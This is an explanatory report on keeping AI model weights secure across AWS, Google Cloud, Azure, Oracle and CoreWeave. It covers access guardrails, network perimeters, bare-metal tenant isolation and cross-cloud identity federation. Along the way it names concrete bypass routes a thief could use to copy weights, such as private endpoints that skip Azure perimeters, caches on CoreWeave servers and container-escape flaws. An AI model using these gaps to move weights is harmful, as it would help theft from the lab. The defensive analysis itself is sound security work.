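Google's equivalent is VPC Service Controls, which, despite the name, doesn't require a VPC. An administrator draws a perimeter around projects and their services. Google Cloud then blocks requests across the boundary by default, even from someone with a valid credential, so an attempt to copy a file from a bucket inside the perimeter to one outside fails. By default, administrators manage perimeters for the whole organisation, but they can delegate control of some perimeters to people lower in the organisation.

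People can copy data freely inside the perimeter, so a single perimeter around the whole lab doesn't keep a research project away from the weight store. The perimeter also covers only Google's own services and doesn't block traffic to other companies' servers on the internet. An attacker who controls a machine inside the perimeter could use that machine's access to read the weights and then send them elsewhere, unless a separate network control stops the transfer.

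Azure has a similarly named feature, the network security perimeter, that works differently. It blocks public traffic to storage and other managed services but doesn't apply to private endpoints, which are Azure's private connections from a virtual network. Microsoft writes, "Connections via private link always succeed." A person who can approve a new private endpoint to the weight store can therefore open a path that the perimeter doesn't check, though the caller still needs permission to read the files.

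New members of an Azure perimeter also start in transition mode, in which a storage account falls back on its old firewall rules when no perimeter rule permits a connection. If the old firewall accepts traffic from anywhere, the perimeter blocks nothing until someone switches the account to enforced mode. According to Microsoft's *Transition to a network security perimeter in Azure*, the perimeter's administrator can set the mode. The example lab should therefore keep the perimeter and the storage account in different subscriptions, with different administrators.

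Oracle lets a lab define a network source, a named set of IP addresses or virtual networks, and use it as a condition in an access policy. The condition applies only to the policy statement that contains it. If another statement lets the same group read a storage bucket without that condition, the group can read the bucket from anywhere.

### One rule on four clouds

Suppose the example lab wants to enforce the following rule on all four general clouds:

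```
only the serving workload may read the weight store
and only from the lab's private network
and no administrator of the store's account can change this
```

The lab keeps each weight store in an account of its own, with no other machines or files, and runs the serving machines in a different account. On Oracle, which the example lab uses for overflow training, the reader is a training job that needs the checkpoints, but the logic is the same. (The lab also serves from CoreWeave, where the rule would have to start from a different set of controls.)

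#### AWS

On AWS, the lab puts two statements in a resource control policy above the store's account:

```
deny reads of the store if the caller is not the serving role
deny reads of the store if the request did not come through the serving network
```

The role check and the network check need separate deny statements, because AWS applies a deny statement only when all of its conditions are true. With a combined statement, AWS would refuse only callers who have the wrong role and are also on the wrong network. A thief with the serving role's credentials could then read the weights from outside the serving network, and the statement wouldn't stop an engineer on that network who was using some other role. With two statements, AWS refuses both of them.

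The sample policies in AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* are a good starting point but deliberately loose. They accept requests from anywhere in the company's networks, from AWS services acting for the customer, and from any role with a particular exception tag. A lab that keeps the tag has to control who can add it, because anyone who can tag a role can exempt it from the network rule. If only one workload reads a store, the lab can probably remove the tag and the other exceptions.

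#### Google Cloud

On Google, the lab needs two separate controls because a deny policy can't include a network condition:

```
deny policy on the folder above the store:
    refuse file reads to everyone except the serving identity
perimeter around the store and serving projects only:
    refuse requests from networks outside it
```

A request must pass both checks. The lab has to confirm that file reads are on Google's list of permissions that customers can deny, and it must not delegate control of the perimeter to anyone who administers the store's project. Once testing is over, it should also turn off the perimeter's dry run mode, which records violations without blocking them, and enforce the perimeter.

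#### Azure

On Azure, the lab can permit the right reader, but has to rely on several indirect measures to exclude everyone else:

```
role assignment: the serving identity may read the store
perimeter in enforced mode: refuse public traffic
Azure Policy on the management group:
    refuse storage account keys
    refuse new role assignments and new private endpoints
    on the store, apart from approved ones
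```

The subscription's administrators can't remove the Azure Policy rules, but those rules act on configuration changes, so they don't remove a role that someone already inherits from a higher level. New storage accounts can also use a setting called "SecuredByPerimeter", which Microsoft described during the feature's public preview. An account created with this setting accepts only private connections, even before it joins a perimeter. If Azure Policy requires the setting, the account is less likely to be exposed in the meantime.

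#### Oracle Cloud

On Oracle, without deny statements, one statement expresses the whole permission:

```
allow the training machines to read files in compartment Weights
    where the request comes from the training network
```

The rest of the rule holds only if no other statement in the tenancy lets another group read those files and the compartment's administrators have no right to write policies. Oracle will enforce the rule as long as the lab meets both conditions, but no single statement prevents someone from later breaking one by mistake. Deny statements would probably close much of this gap in a tenancy that has enabled them.

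#### What each cloud enforces

In the table, "fully" means that a rule set above the account blocks the action, whatever the account's administrators do. "Partly" means that the cloud enforces the rule but leaves a known way around it. "By convention" means that the lab relies on people not to add the wrong permission. The ratings assume that the lab has set everything up correctly and does not use Oracle's deny statements.

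| Cloud | Only the serving workload reads | Only from the private network | Store's administrators can't change it | Who can still lift the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Fully, apart from service-linked roles | Fully, apart from service-linked roles | Fully, while the account stays in the organisation | Administrators of the management account |
| Google Cloud | Fully, if file reads are on the list of deniable permissions | Fully, with an enforced perimeter | Fully, if the lab sets both controls above the project | Organisation-level administrators of deny policies and perimeters |
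| Azure | Partly: inherited roles still apply | Partly: private endpoints bypass the perimeter | Partly: Azure Policy holds, but covers only configuration | Management group owners, and any Global Administrator who elevates their access |
| Oracle Cloud | By convention: any other statement can add readers | Partly: the condition covers only its own statement | By convention: they must not have the right to write policies | Members of the Administrators group |

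In each cloud, people with top administrative roles can remove the rule that separates environments. A lab can make this harder by requiring two people to approve any use of those roles, and by sending logs of their use somewhere the people who hold them can't delete them.

The rule also depends on how each cloud decides that a program is the serving workload. Normally, the cloud gives an identity to a machine when someone starts it, so a person who can start machines in the serving account can often start one that qualifies. On Oracle, for example, a lab may define the group of trusted machines as every machine in a certain compartment. An administrator of that compartment can then create a new machine, log in to it and read the weights from the correct network. The example lab therefore needs guardrails on the serving account too, covering who can start machines with the serving identity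 and who can log in to them. (Proving such an identity to a different cloud is a separate problem.)

Even if every part of the rule works, it protects only the copy stored in the bucket, because the machines that hold live copies meet all its conditions.

### Does a common policy layer make the clouds equivalent?

Few labs would set all this up by hand. Terraform, the best-known tool for this, reads text files that describe machines, networks and permissions, then creates them through each cloud's management interface. Some engineers argue that a common policy layer like this makes the clouds equivalent, so a lab can write its security rules once for every cloud.

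The argument rests on three premises:

1. Every cloud has the same basic parts, such as accounts, identities, buckets and networks.
2. The tool turns one description into the same behaviour on each cloud.
3. The tool manages every rule that affects the result.

Buckets and networks are roughly equivalent across providers, but guardrails are much less so. For example, an AWS resource control policy checks each request to read a file, while an Azure Policy rule checks how someone has configured the storage.

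Terraform isn't really designed to do what the second premise requires. Its resource types generally belong to one cloud. For example, *google_iam_deny_policy* creates a Google deny policy and can't be used on Azure. The example lab would still write four different rules, though in one notation, with one review process and one history of changes. That helps, but it doesn't make the rules mean the same thing.

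A lab could build the common layer itself as a template. An engineer would enter who may read the weights and from which network, and the template would generate the rules for each cloud. Whoever writes the template has to decide what it should do on a cloud that lacks an equivalent control. Engineers who later use it fill in the same two fields for AWS and Oracle, and may assume that the protection is the same.

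#### Where translation loses meaning

Google Cloud and Azure perimeters have different defaults. A new Google perimeter in enforced mode blocks requests across its boundary, while new members of an Azure perimeter start in transition mode. If a template creates a perimeter on each cloud without setting the mode, the Google store may be closed to the internet and the Azure store open to it, even though the lab's inventory would list both as having a perimeter.

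The clouds also evaluate access rules in different orders. Google first checks whether a person is eligible to reach the resource, then looks for denials, then for grants. On AWS, an explicit denial beats any grant, but some grants on a bucket can bypass limits on an identity that fall short of an explicit denial. For example, a bucket policy that names a particular login session can let it in despite a permissions boundary, which caps what a role can do. An engineer who translated a Google eligibility limit into a permissions boundary would therefore get a weaker rule. Oracle adds up the allow statements, so any grant counts and the order doesn't matter.

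Clouds also treat missing information differently. If Google can't evaluate the condition in a deny rule, it applies the denial. AWS notes that a request may not contain the value that a rule checks, so the result there depends on how the engineer wrote the comparison. If a request arrives over the internet with no private network attached, "deny unless the network is X" blocks it, but "deny if the network is Y" does not. A template that converts a list of forbidden networks into a list of approved ones, or the reverse, therefore changes what happens to these requests.

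Some protections interfere with other features. Microsoft doesn't support automatic replication between storage accounts when either is in a network security perimeter. A lab that uses automatic replication to copy new weights to several regions on AWS would need a different method on Azure or have to leave the storage accounts outside the perimeter. Engineers under pressure to release a model may well choose to leave them outside.

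Logs are the hardest part to make equivalent. All four clouds normally leave the logging of file reads off, and the setting is in a different place on each. On Google, the policy that grants access can also exempt named people from the log of data reads, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies*. Someone with permission to edit the project's policy could add a reader and keep that person's reads out of the log, unless the lab has set the logging above the project level. A reviewer who knows AWS wouldn't expect to find logging exemptions in an access policy.

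Microsoft advises Azure customers to send logs from a protected service to a destination inside the same perimeter. However, it doesn't support perimeters for log workspaces that use Microsoft Sentinel, its security monitoring product. If a lab follows the advice and adds such a workspace to a perimeter, Azure automatically disables the workspace's detection rules. Engineers who know about this conflict can avoid it by sending the logs through another permitted destination, such as Event Hubs, Microsoft's data-streaming service.

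Permission changes take effect at different speeds on different clouds. Google warns that access changes take time to spread through its systems. A thief copying at 10 gigabits per second could take another 75 gigabytes, or nearly 4% of the example lab's weights, during each minute of delay. An emergency plan that relies on removing permissions may therefore be adequate on one cloud and too slow on another.

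#### Rules outside the tool

The third premise, that the tool manages every rule that matters, is often false even on a single cloud. NDX:Try's *Service Control Policies* documents a UK government organisation on AWS with 19 service control policies. Terraform manages four of them, two AWS tools together manage twelve, a separate system manages two, and the last is the AWS default. Someone who reviewed only the Terraform files would miss 15 of the 19. The government team compiled its list by querying AWS directly for the policies in force, which is better than reading any one tool's files.

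Terraform can compare its files with the resources it manages, but it doesn't normally detect a grant created outside it. Engineers make urgent changes by hand, and older accounts may predate Terraform. A lab with five providers is likely to have more of these gaps.

A tool that sets guardrails on all four clouds carries the same risk as Anthropic's coordination layer, because every provider has to accept its identity. Anyone who can change the tool's files and get the change approved can remove a guardrail from all four clouds in one step. Separate administrators for each cloud would be less efficient, but a thief would have to compromise more than one of them.

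#### The case for a weaker common rule

Defenders of common layers can still argue that a simple rule that works everywhere is better than four strong rules that nobody fully understands. Labs have few engineers who know all four clouds well, and a mistake in a strong rule can make it ineffective. Such mistakes are easy to make. In the AWS example above, a single statement with two sensible conditions would have let in the thief it was meant to stop. AWS says that long policies listing individual networks are hard to audit, and it recommends testing guardrails on a few accounts first because a bad one can lock people out.

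A weaker common rule might be that no weight store is public, no one uses permanent storage keys, and every read is recorded in a log that the store's administrators can't change. The example lab could apply this rule to all four clouds and explain it quickly to an auditor. It would prevent leaks caused by someone accidentally making a bucket public. It wouldn't stop a thief with a temporary credential stolen from a serving machine, but the network condition in the stronger rule would.

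The choice therefore depends on whether a lab is more likely to lose its weights through its own mistakes or to a capable attacker with a valid credential. Simplicity helps most against mistakes. But frontier weights are small enough to copy in half an hour and valuable enough to attract professional thieves, so it seems reckless to give up the network condition on AWS and Google just because Azure and Oracle enforce it less completely.

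The argument about checking is stronger if the lab applies it to tests. The lab can write the strongest rule that each cloud supports and then make the same four attempts on every cloud:

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Serving identity reads from the serving network | Succeeds |
| Serving identity reads from outside the network | Fails |
| Another identity reads from the serving network | Fails |
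| An administrator of the store's account tries to remove the rule | Fails |

This makes 16 attempts across the four general clouds, or 20 with CoreWeave, and a small program could run them every hour using a harmless test file in each store. Engineers could read the results without knowing the details of any cloud's policy language. The tests would catch an Azure perimeter still in transition mode or an AWS rule with its conditions combined, because in either case a read that should fail would succeed. They would miss some routes to the weights, such as an old Oracle statement that admits a group the test never uses, so someone who knows each cloud still has to read the policies from time to time.

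## How GPU clouds separate customers on bare-metal servers

The example lab also serves its model from CoreWeave, which separates customers differently from the four general clouds. It rents out bare metal, meaning the customer gets a whole server with no virtualisation layer beneath the operating system.

CoreWeave's customers nearly always rent whole GPU servers, so it doesn't need to split one between customers, as Nanos, Nishball and Patel explain in *CoreWeave*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis. When a lab rents a whole server, no other customer's program runs on it, so another customer can't break out of a virtual machine there to read the lab's memory. But the server still shares networks with other customers' servers, the provider can still manage it remotely, and another customer may use it next. A bare-metal provider has to separate customers at each of these points.

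The best independent evidence of how well GPU clouds (also called neoclouds) separate customers comes from ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's comparison of these providers. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) previewed the security results of its third edition in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. Between April and July 2026, they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth as customers. They compared software versions with published security bulletins, looked for wrong settings, and interviewed providers and their users. They reported only kinds of problems that were already public, so a skilled attacker might well have found more.

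### The network card

CoreWeave offers its servers through Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to a group of servers called a cluster. Each server in this service has a BlueField-3 card from Nvidia, a small computer with its own processor and operating system, and the server's ordinary network traffic passes through this card. According to CoreWeave's *Nimbus*, the company's software on the card controls which private networks the server belongs to and applies the firewall rules. It also keeps each customer's traffic in a separate virtual network, so the data centre's switches only have to forward packets.

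The customer has full control of the server, so this separation works only if the customer can't also control the card. A customer who could change the card's software might remove the rules that keep its traffic apart from other customers' traffic. That customer's server could then join the private network from which a lab's weight store accepts requests.

Nanos and colleagues point out that Nvidia's default mode for these cards trusts the server's administrator. That is reasonable in a company's own data centre, but in a GPU cloud the administrator is the customer. The testers checked only a handful of providers for an open link from the server to the card, and found one on at least one server. A provider can close the link by switching the card to Nvidia's "zero-trust" mode. It should also reinstall the card's software between customers, because reinstalling the server doesn't undo changes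 to the card. Closing the link probably also limits the harm from flaws in the card's management interface, such as CVE-2025-23299, which may let a highly privileged user run their own code.

Nvidia's software for running bare-metal fleets follows a stricter principle, which Nvidia states as "the machine is untrustworthy". CoreWeave says the card's processors run in isolation from the server's, which fits the stricter mode, but the example lab should ask for that mode by name. It should also ask whether every server it rents has a card. CoreWeave says in its security architecture description that each server in its Kubernetes service has one, but mentions only "supported" servers in its overview.

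### The network between accelerators

Training clusters have a second, faster network, often InfiniBand, that connects the GPUs in different servers. The servers use it to exchange updates to the weights during training. InfiniBand separates customers with partition keys, which control which machines can communicate with each other. Other keys protect the network's settings and the memory that one server opens to another.

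If a provider misconfigures the partition keys, customers can discover each other's servers. Nanos and colleagues saw this twice. On one cluster, the provider had created a new partition but left the default one active, and the testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers'. On another, the testers' four servers belonged to both the correct partition and the default one, which held every machine on the network. The testers could find 80 machines, but a basic connection test between their own four failed. The provider had also left out a management key, which it blamed on rushing to hand over the cluster.

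Seeing a server's name is much less serious than reading its memory, and neither finding shows that anyone could have copied weights. The explanation about the rush is still worrying, because a lab short of capacity wants its clusters early. A lab can check this boundary itself by using standard diagnostic tools to count the machines it can see and comparing the total with the number it rents.

CoreWeave gives each customer a different InfiniBand partition key. Some InfiniBand switches can do part of the arithmetic on data passing through them, a feature called SHARP. According to the 2025 ClusterMAX review, CoreWeave doesn't allow SHARP on shared InfiniBand networks for its highest-security customers.

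### The management controller

A server's baseboard management controller is a small computer on the motherboard that keeps running when the server is off. The provider's staff use it to restart the server, install an operating system and update firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. An intruder who controls it can do the same at a level below the lab's own software. The lab might notice only that the server had gone down for a few minutes.

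Some providers had left the network connecting these controllers open, which let the testers see information about other customers. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro publish advisories about flaws in the controllers and normally fix them with new firmware. The provider is usually responsible for installing that firmware on a rented server. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of the GPU clouds they tested had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

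CoreWeave disables both of the usual connections between a server's operating system and its controller, and stops the controllers from communicating with each other. It also checks cryptographically that each server's firmware is genuine. However, it gives very large customers access to the controllers of their own servers through a restricted gateway. A frontier lab may well qualify, and would then have to protect its access to the gateway as carefully as its access to the weight store.

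### Cleaning a server between customers

Customers use the same bare-metal server one after another, and servers also leave a cluster for repair during a contract. If the provider doesn't clean a server properly, the next customer could find a lab's weights on the disks. A previous customer could also have altered the firmware of a server that the lab is about to use.

CoreWeave's *Local Object Transport Accelerator (LOTA)* describes a cache that keeps recently read files on the servers' own disks so that they load faster next time. Each server contributes 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 TB) by default, so the caches on two servers can hold all 2 TB of the example lab's weights. CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle* describes the servers as "stateless" and without local data storage, which seems to conflict with the cache unless that description covers only the operating system.

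Before a server moves to another customer, CoreWeave restarts it over the network into a clean state. Restarting from a fresh system image doesn't by itself erase a disk. Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* lists more steps, including securely erasing the drives, overwriting memory, clearing InfiniBand settings and resetting the platform. CoreWeave encrypts cached files on disk, which protects them if the key is deleted by the time the rental ends. One provider in the ClusterMAX tests passed servers between customers without a fresh installation. The example lab's contract should commit the provider to each of Nvidia's steps, including for servers sent away for repair.

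### Containers and shared control software

Most AI programs run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Containers on one server share its operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. In July 2025, Nvidia disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container run code with full control of the server. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 by stopping settings in the container from reaching the privileged part of the toolkit.

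A year later, the ClusterMAX testers still found the old version in use. At multiple providers, their test program escaped its container and took full control of the virtual machine around it. The testers didn't try to break out of the virtual machine, which was a second barrier between them and other customers.

A bare-metal server has no virtual machine to stop the escape, but a program that gets out of its container is still on a server that only the lab uses. This protects the lab from other customers, but not from a bad container that the lab runs itself. If a researcher's experiment shares a server with the live copy of the model, an escape could expose the weights, so the example lab should run experiments in a different cluster from the one that serves the public. CoreWeave takes responsibility for the system images and drivers in its Kubernetes service, so it is probably also responsible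 for updating the toolkit there. On bare-metal servers without that service, the lab would have to update it.

The most serious failures in the tests came from providers that shared control software among customers. One provider ran a single Kubernetes control system for several customers, against its software supplier's advice, and some of the software was more than two years old. Nanos and colleagues used two accounts they controlled to show that one customer could run code in another's environment. A company selling access to open AI models was a customer on the same infrastructure. The provider took a few months to fix the problem, mainly by upgrading and following the supplier's advice. Another provider had given its monitoring dashboard an access token that could read every customer's logs, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency.

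These cases don't establish how many GPU clouds are unsafe. Despite the "most" in the headline, Nanos and colleagues describe individual failures, with phrases such as "at least one", and give no pass rate across the 25 providers. Providers also supplied the clusters for testing, and at least one of those was unfinished. SemiAnalysis sells research about this industry, so it benefits from striking results. Still, the cases are probably sound, because the testers reported every problem to the provider and then either confirmed the fix or received written confirmation of it. General clouds had lapses too, such as an Azure environment with an Nvidia driver older than the minimum safe version.

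*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), the previous edition of the ratings, covered 84 providers and gave its top rating to CoreWeave. It called CoreWeave the only GPU cloud with a "hyperscaler mentality", meaning one that approached security as the largest clouds do. It also reported that CoreWeave's restrictions frustrate expert users, who lose some standard system tools and resort to awkward workarounds. A good result for CoreWeave is weak evidence about a lab's smaller suppliers.

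### The weight store rule on CoreWeave

On GPU clouds, as on the general clouds, the example lab wants to limit who can read the weights, which networks they can read them from, and who can change those limits.

CoreWeave's equivalent of an AWS account is the organisation, which contains the lab's users, clusters, private networks and storage buckets. By default, every user in an organisation can sign in to all its clusters. Roles limit what each user can do, but they apply across all clusters. The lab can control who signs in to a particular cluster by connecting its own identity system. For stronger separation, it has to ask CoreWeave's support staff about using several organisations, whereas on AWS it can create a new account itself.

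Permissions are also split across separate systems. CoreWeave's *IAM Access Policies* (2025) explains that the policies for its web console don't control the interface that programs use to read stored files, or permissions inside a Kubernetes cluster, so an auditor has to check all three to find out who can reach the weights. CoreWeave also maintains default policies that a customer can't delete, and it adds new roles to them automatically, so a person on the Administrator policy can gain powers that nobody at the lab has reviewed. The lab can prevent this by removing everyone from that policy and writing its own.

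For stored files, CoreWeave checks an organisation policy and then the bucket's policy, if it has one, and both must allow the request. The example lab could write:

```
organisation policy:
    allow the serving workload to read the store
bucket policy on the store:
    allow the serving workload to read
    deny reads by anyone else
    deny reads from outside the lab's address range
```

According to CoreWeave's *AI Object Storage group-based access control* (2026), a bucket policy can name a workload identity and, since July 2026, can also match groups listed in the workload's token. The lab can therefore write the first part of the rule into a bucket policy.

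The network part is weaker because CoreWeave's published examples limit requests by IP address, while an AWS policy can name the private network itself. The lab has to keep the address list up to date and test which address the store receives for requests that come through the cache. For general use, CoreWeave recommends a looser condition that accepts requests with no source address, so that its inventory reporting service can write to a bucket. A weight store doesn't need to receive those reports, so the lab should send them to another bucket and use the strict condition.

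CoreWeave has no equivalent of an AWS guardrail for the third part. Organisation policies are at the top of its hierarchy, and anyone with the Object Storage Admin role can edit them. The role doesn't include permission to read files, but its holder can write a policy that grants that permission. CoreWeave checks requests to replace a bucket's policy only against the organisation policies, so a bucket policy can't prevent its own replacement. In the four hourly tests, the administrator's attempt to remove the rule would succeed on CoreWeave.

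CoreWeave's organisation policies also don't apply to requests from people who haven't signed in. If a bucket policy admits the whole internet, no organisation policy can block those requests, whereas a resource control policy on AWS could. CoreWeave warns customers not to store model weights in public buckets.

The lab can make up for some of this. It could ask for a second organisation for only the weight store, and let the serving workload in the main organisation read from it. The serving cluster's administrators then couldn't change the store's rules, although the second organisation's storage administrators still could. CoreWeave also supports encryption with customer-supplied keys, so the lab can keep the key out of the storage administrators' reach, as it can on AWS.

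An attacker could also get the weights from the cache. CoreWeave says that anyone with administrative access to a server can read the decrypted data in its cache, regardless of storage policies. Other programs in the cluster can also reach the cache over the network unless the lab adds a rule to restrict access. CoreWeave recommends running only trusted workloads in such clusters. The lab could also set its loading software not to cache the weights, but servers would then start more slowly.

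On the scale used for the general clouds, CoreWeave rates as follows:

| Part of the rule | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the serving workload reads | Partly | Server administrators, and possibly other programs in the cluster, can reach cached weights |
| Only from the private network | Partly | The documented examples depend on a list of IP addresses |
| Store's administrators can't change it | By convention | Storage administrators can rewrite both policies |

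Audit logging is set separately for each bucket, so the lab has to confirm that it is on for the weight store. CoreWeave can forward monitoring data to outside destinations, and the lab should check whether this includes the storage logs. If a bucket is public, the log identifies anonymous readers only by IP address.

CoreWeave employees have no standing access to a customer's cluster, according to the company's *Support access management*. They request access for a particular purpose, and approved access ends after eight hours. The customer can approve or deny these requests only if it has enabled a feature that CoreWeave released in March 2026. The example lab should enable it and assign approvals to people who don't administer the weight store.

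### A cluster with no other customers

Frontier labs avoid many of these failures by renting dedicated bare-metal clusters. According to Nanos and colleagues, the labs generally give the provider's staff only read-only access to their systems. Because a lab then shares neither its servers nor its control software with other customers, it faces far less risk from them. It also has to trust less of the provider's software, which helps if the provider is slow to install updates.

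On CoreWeave's Kubernetes service, CoreWeave maintains the control plane, the system images and the drivers, and replaces faulty hardware. A lab that rents servers without this service must itself patch the operating system and container software, write the network rules and watch for intruders on thousands of machines. It still depends on the provider for the management controllers and the building.

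For the example lab, which already has engineers working on four other clouds, CoreWeave's managed service in a cluster used only for serving is probably safer than plain servers. Plain servers would be the better choice with a provider that patches slowly or shares control software among customers, if the lab has enough staff to maintain them.

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for physical security at data centres and for platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety plans. It said both areas matter more as its own data centres and bare-metal deployments grow. The goals are part of a wider programme to harden its systems, and Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of the listed improvements by 1 July 2027.

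In the same update, Anthropic said that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices, but had not focused on equally strict physical controls. It plans to run inference in isolated environments soon. CoreWeave's capacity for Anthropic was due to start arriving in 2026, so some bare-metal servers will probably run Claude well before the target date for the new goals.

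## How a workload on one cloud proves its identity to another

Each cloud can identify the machines it started, but the example lab's programs at one provider regularly need files held by another. AWS has no record of a machine that Google started, so the machine has to prove its identity some other way.

### Stored keys

The older method is a long-lived key. An engineer creates an access key on one cloud and stores it on the other, where a program uses it like a password. The key usually has no expiry date, and it works from any computer unless someone has restricted it to certain networks.

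A stored key makes one cloud's security depend on another's. If the example lab keeps a key to its AWS weight store on CoreWeave, anyone who finds the key there can use it on AWS. Engineers also copy keys into configuration files, backups and test scripts. Replacing a key means finding every program that uses it, so teams put it off. *State of Cloud Security*, a report by Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring software, concluded that organisations struggle to manage long-lived credentials securely, especially at scale, and should avoid them altogether.

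### Identity federation

Identity federation replaces the stored key with a signed token from the cloud where the program runs. According to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026), Google introduced the term "workload identity federation" in 2021 and other providers adopted it. The paper describes federation as a practice that cloud vendors developed, not a single standard. Most versions use tokens that follow OpenID Connect (OIDC), a widely used standard for proving identity.

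The exchange has four steps:

1. The workload asks its home cloud for a token. It doesn't need a password, because the home cloud already knows which identity it gave the machine.
2. The home cloud returns a short piece of signed text. Its main fields are the issuer (the system that signed it), the subject (the workload it describes), the audience (the recipient it is meant for) and an expiry time.
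3. The workload sends the token to the receiving cloud, which checks the signature and compares the fields with the lab's trust policy.
4. If everything matches, the receiving cloud returns a short-lived credential with the permissions that the lab chose for that workload.

The issuer signs tokens with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to create them. Anyone can set up an issuer, so the receiving cloud must first confirm that the lab trusts this one. In the sequence AWS gives for its own tokens, the recipient checks that the issuer is on its list of trusted issuers before fetching the public keys.

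The audience field stops a recipient from reusing a token elsewhere. Suppose a serving job also identifies itself to an outside monitoring company with a token. The company could present that token to AWS until it expires. If the trust policy checks the audience, AWS will refuse the token because it was meant for the monitoring company.

Federation still relies on the home cloud's security. Anyone who can start a job under the serving identity on Google can get a valid token for the AWS store, and anyone who obtains Google's signing key can forge one.

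### A serving job on Google Cloud reads a weight file on AWS

Suppose the example lab's serving job on Google Cloud needs one 2 TB weight file from a bucket on AWS. The job runs under a service account, Google's name for an identity that belongs to a program. It asks Google for a token with these fields:

```
issuer:               Google
subject:              104400000000000000017
authorised party:     104400000000000000017
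audience:             example-lab-aws-weights
organisation number:  123456
expires:              one hour after issue
```

The subject is the service account's permanent number. The authorised party is the client that Google issued the token to, which here is the same account. The lab chooses the audience, and the organisation number identifies the lab's Google organisation.

On AWS, the lab creates a role that can read only this file and gives it a trust policy:

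```
accept a token from Google
    if subject             = 104400000000000000017
    and authorised party   = 104400000000000000017
    and audience           = example-lab-aws-weights
    and organisation       = 123456
```

The condition names in the real policy are misleading. For Google tokens, AWS's "aud" condition, short for audience, checks the authorised party if the token has one. The "oaud" condition checks the token's actual audience. If an engineer puts the audience under "aud", the exchange fails. Putting the service account's number there makes the exchange work, but the policy then doesn't check the audience, so AWS would accept the token that the job sent to the monitoring company. The policy needs the service account's number under "aud" and the audience under "oaud".

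AWS added the organisation number in February 2026, as one of several fields specific to particular issuers. Customers can use these fields in trust policies and in resource control policies, which limit access to files and roles (AWS, 2026). The example lab can therefore require its own organisation number in a resource control policy set above the account, so that a carelessly written trust policy can't admit a Google identity from another company.

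Checking only the organisation number, as AWS's sample policy for this field does, isn't enough because any identity in the lab's Google organisation could then use the role, including one that belongs to a researcher's experiment. AWS also advises against relying on the email address in a token, because it can change and may not be unique.

If the token passes its checks, AWS returns a temporary credential. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the credential lasts an hour by default, and the lab can set any period from 15 minutes to 12 hours. The file takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, so a job with 15-minute credentials would have to repeat the exchange once during the download. A thief with a one-hour credential would have time to copy the file twice.

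The storage rule described earlier would still block this read, because the request comes from Google and not through the lab's private network on AWS. The lab would need to connect the two networks privately or put the file in a separate release bucket with its own network rule.

### What each provider accepts and issues

AWS has long accepted tokens from outside. In November 2025 it began issuing general-purpose tokens that other clouds can check, as an alternative to long-term credentials and "complex workarounds" (AWS, 2025). A lab has to switch on the feature for each account, and each account then has its own issuer. Tokens last between one minute and an hour, with a default of five minutes, according to AWS's *Getting started with outbound identity federation*. AWS doesn't accept these tokens for federation back into AWS.

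Besides the role's name, an AWS token can contain the account, the organisation and, for a virtual machine, the identifiers of the machine and its private network (AWS, *Understanding token claims*). If the receiving cloud can check these fields, the lab can require that a token come from the right role on the right network. The lab can also limit which audiences a role may request tokens for and how long those tokens last.

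Google Cloud accepts the widest range of identities. Its *Workload Identity Federation* lists AWS and Azure workloads, any issuer that supports OIDC or the older SAML standard, and client certificates. The lab chooses which token fields Google should read and sets a condition they must meet. Google Cloud recommends a new identity pool (the container for outside identities) for each outside environment, which helps keep a test cluster from gaining production access.

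Azure is the strictest. According to Microsoft's *Flexible federated identity credentials (preview)*, the issuer, subject and audience must each exactly match the values the lab entered, and matching by pattern is still a preview feature. Exact matching rules out a misplaced wildcard but requires more entries, and Microsoft allows only 20 for each application or managed identity. An application's owner can add an entry, as can anyone with one of four roles in the lab's directory. The lab should therefore check who owns the applications that can read its weights.

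Microsoft warns that Azure also saves incorrect values without an error, and the mistake appears only when a workload tries to exchange a token. A mistyped subject will probably just break the job, but if it matches the subject of another real workload, that workload gains access.

Oracle Cloud exchanges a token issued outside Oracle for a session token. In an example from Oracle, the lab's trust configuration contains the issuer, its public key, the application allowed to request the exchange, and the fields to pass to Oracle's access policies. A session that acts as a user lasts up to 60 minutes. Oracle later added sessions that act as a resource, such as a machine, and can last longer, according to Oracle A-Team, a group of Oracle specialists.

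Oracle explains that its user session token contains the caller's public key, and that the caller must prove it has the matching private key. This would help any lab, because someone who copies only the token from a log can't use it. An intruder who controls the machine could probably take both the token and the private key.

In the other direction, an Oracle machine's built-in token doesn't work directly with Google. Oracle A-Team explains in another guide that the workload must first exchange it for a token from the lab's Oracle identity domain, which outside services can verify. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* describes the same step for Oracle workloads that call OpenAI's service.

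CoreWeave says it exchanges outside tokens for object storage access keys that last up to 12 hours. Each Kubernetes cluster on CoreWeave also issues its own tokens and publishes the information other clouds need to check them. The lab can therefore configure AWS to accept tokens from its serving cluster but not from its research cluster.

| Provider | Accepts | Fields a trust policy can test | Credential lasts | Issues for use elsewhere |
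|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | OIDC tokens | Subject, audience and extra fields for some issuers | 15 minutes to 12 hours | Tokens lasting 1 to 60 minutes, with one issuer per account |
| Google Cloud | OIDC and SAML tokens, client certificates, AWS and Azure identities | Any field that the lab maps | Usually about an hour | Tokens from an issuer that all customers share |
| Azure | OIDC tokens | Issuer, subject and audience, with others in preview | Usually 60 to 90 minutes | Tokens from the customer's own directory |
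| Oracle Cloud | Tokens from an issuer that the lab registers | Issuer, plus fields passed on to access policies | Up to 60 minutes, or longer for resource sessions | Identity-domain tokens, after an extra exchange |
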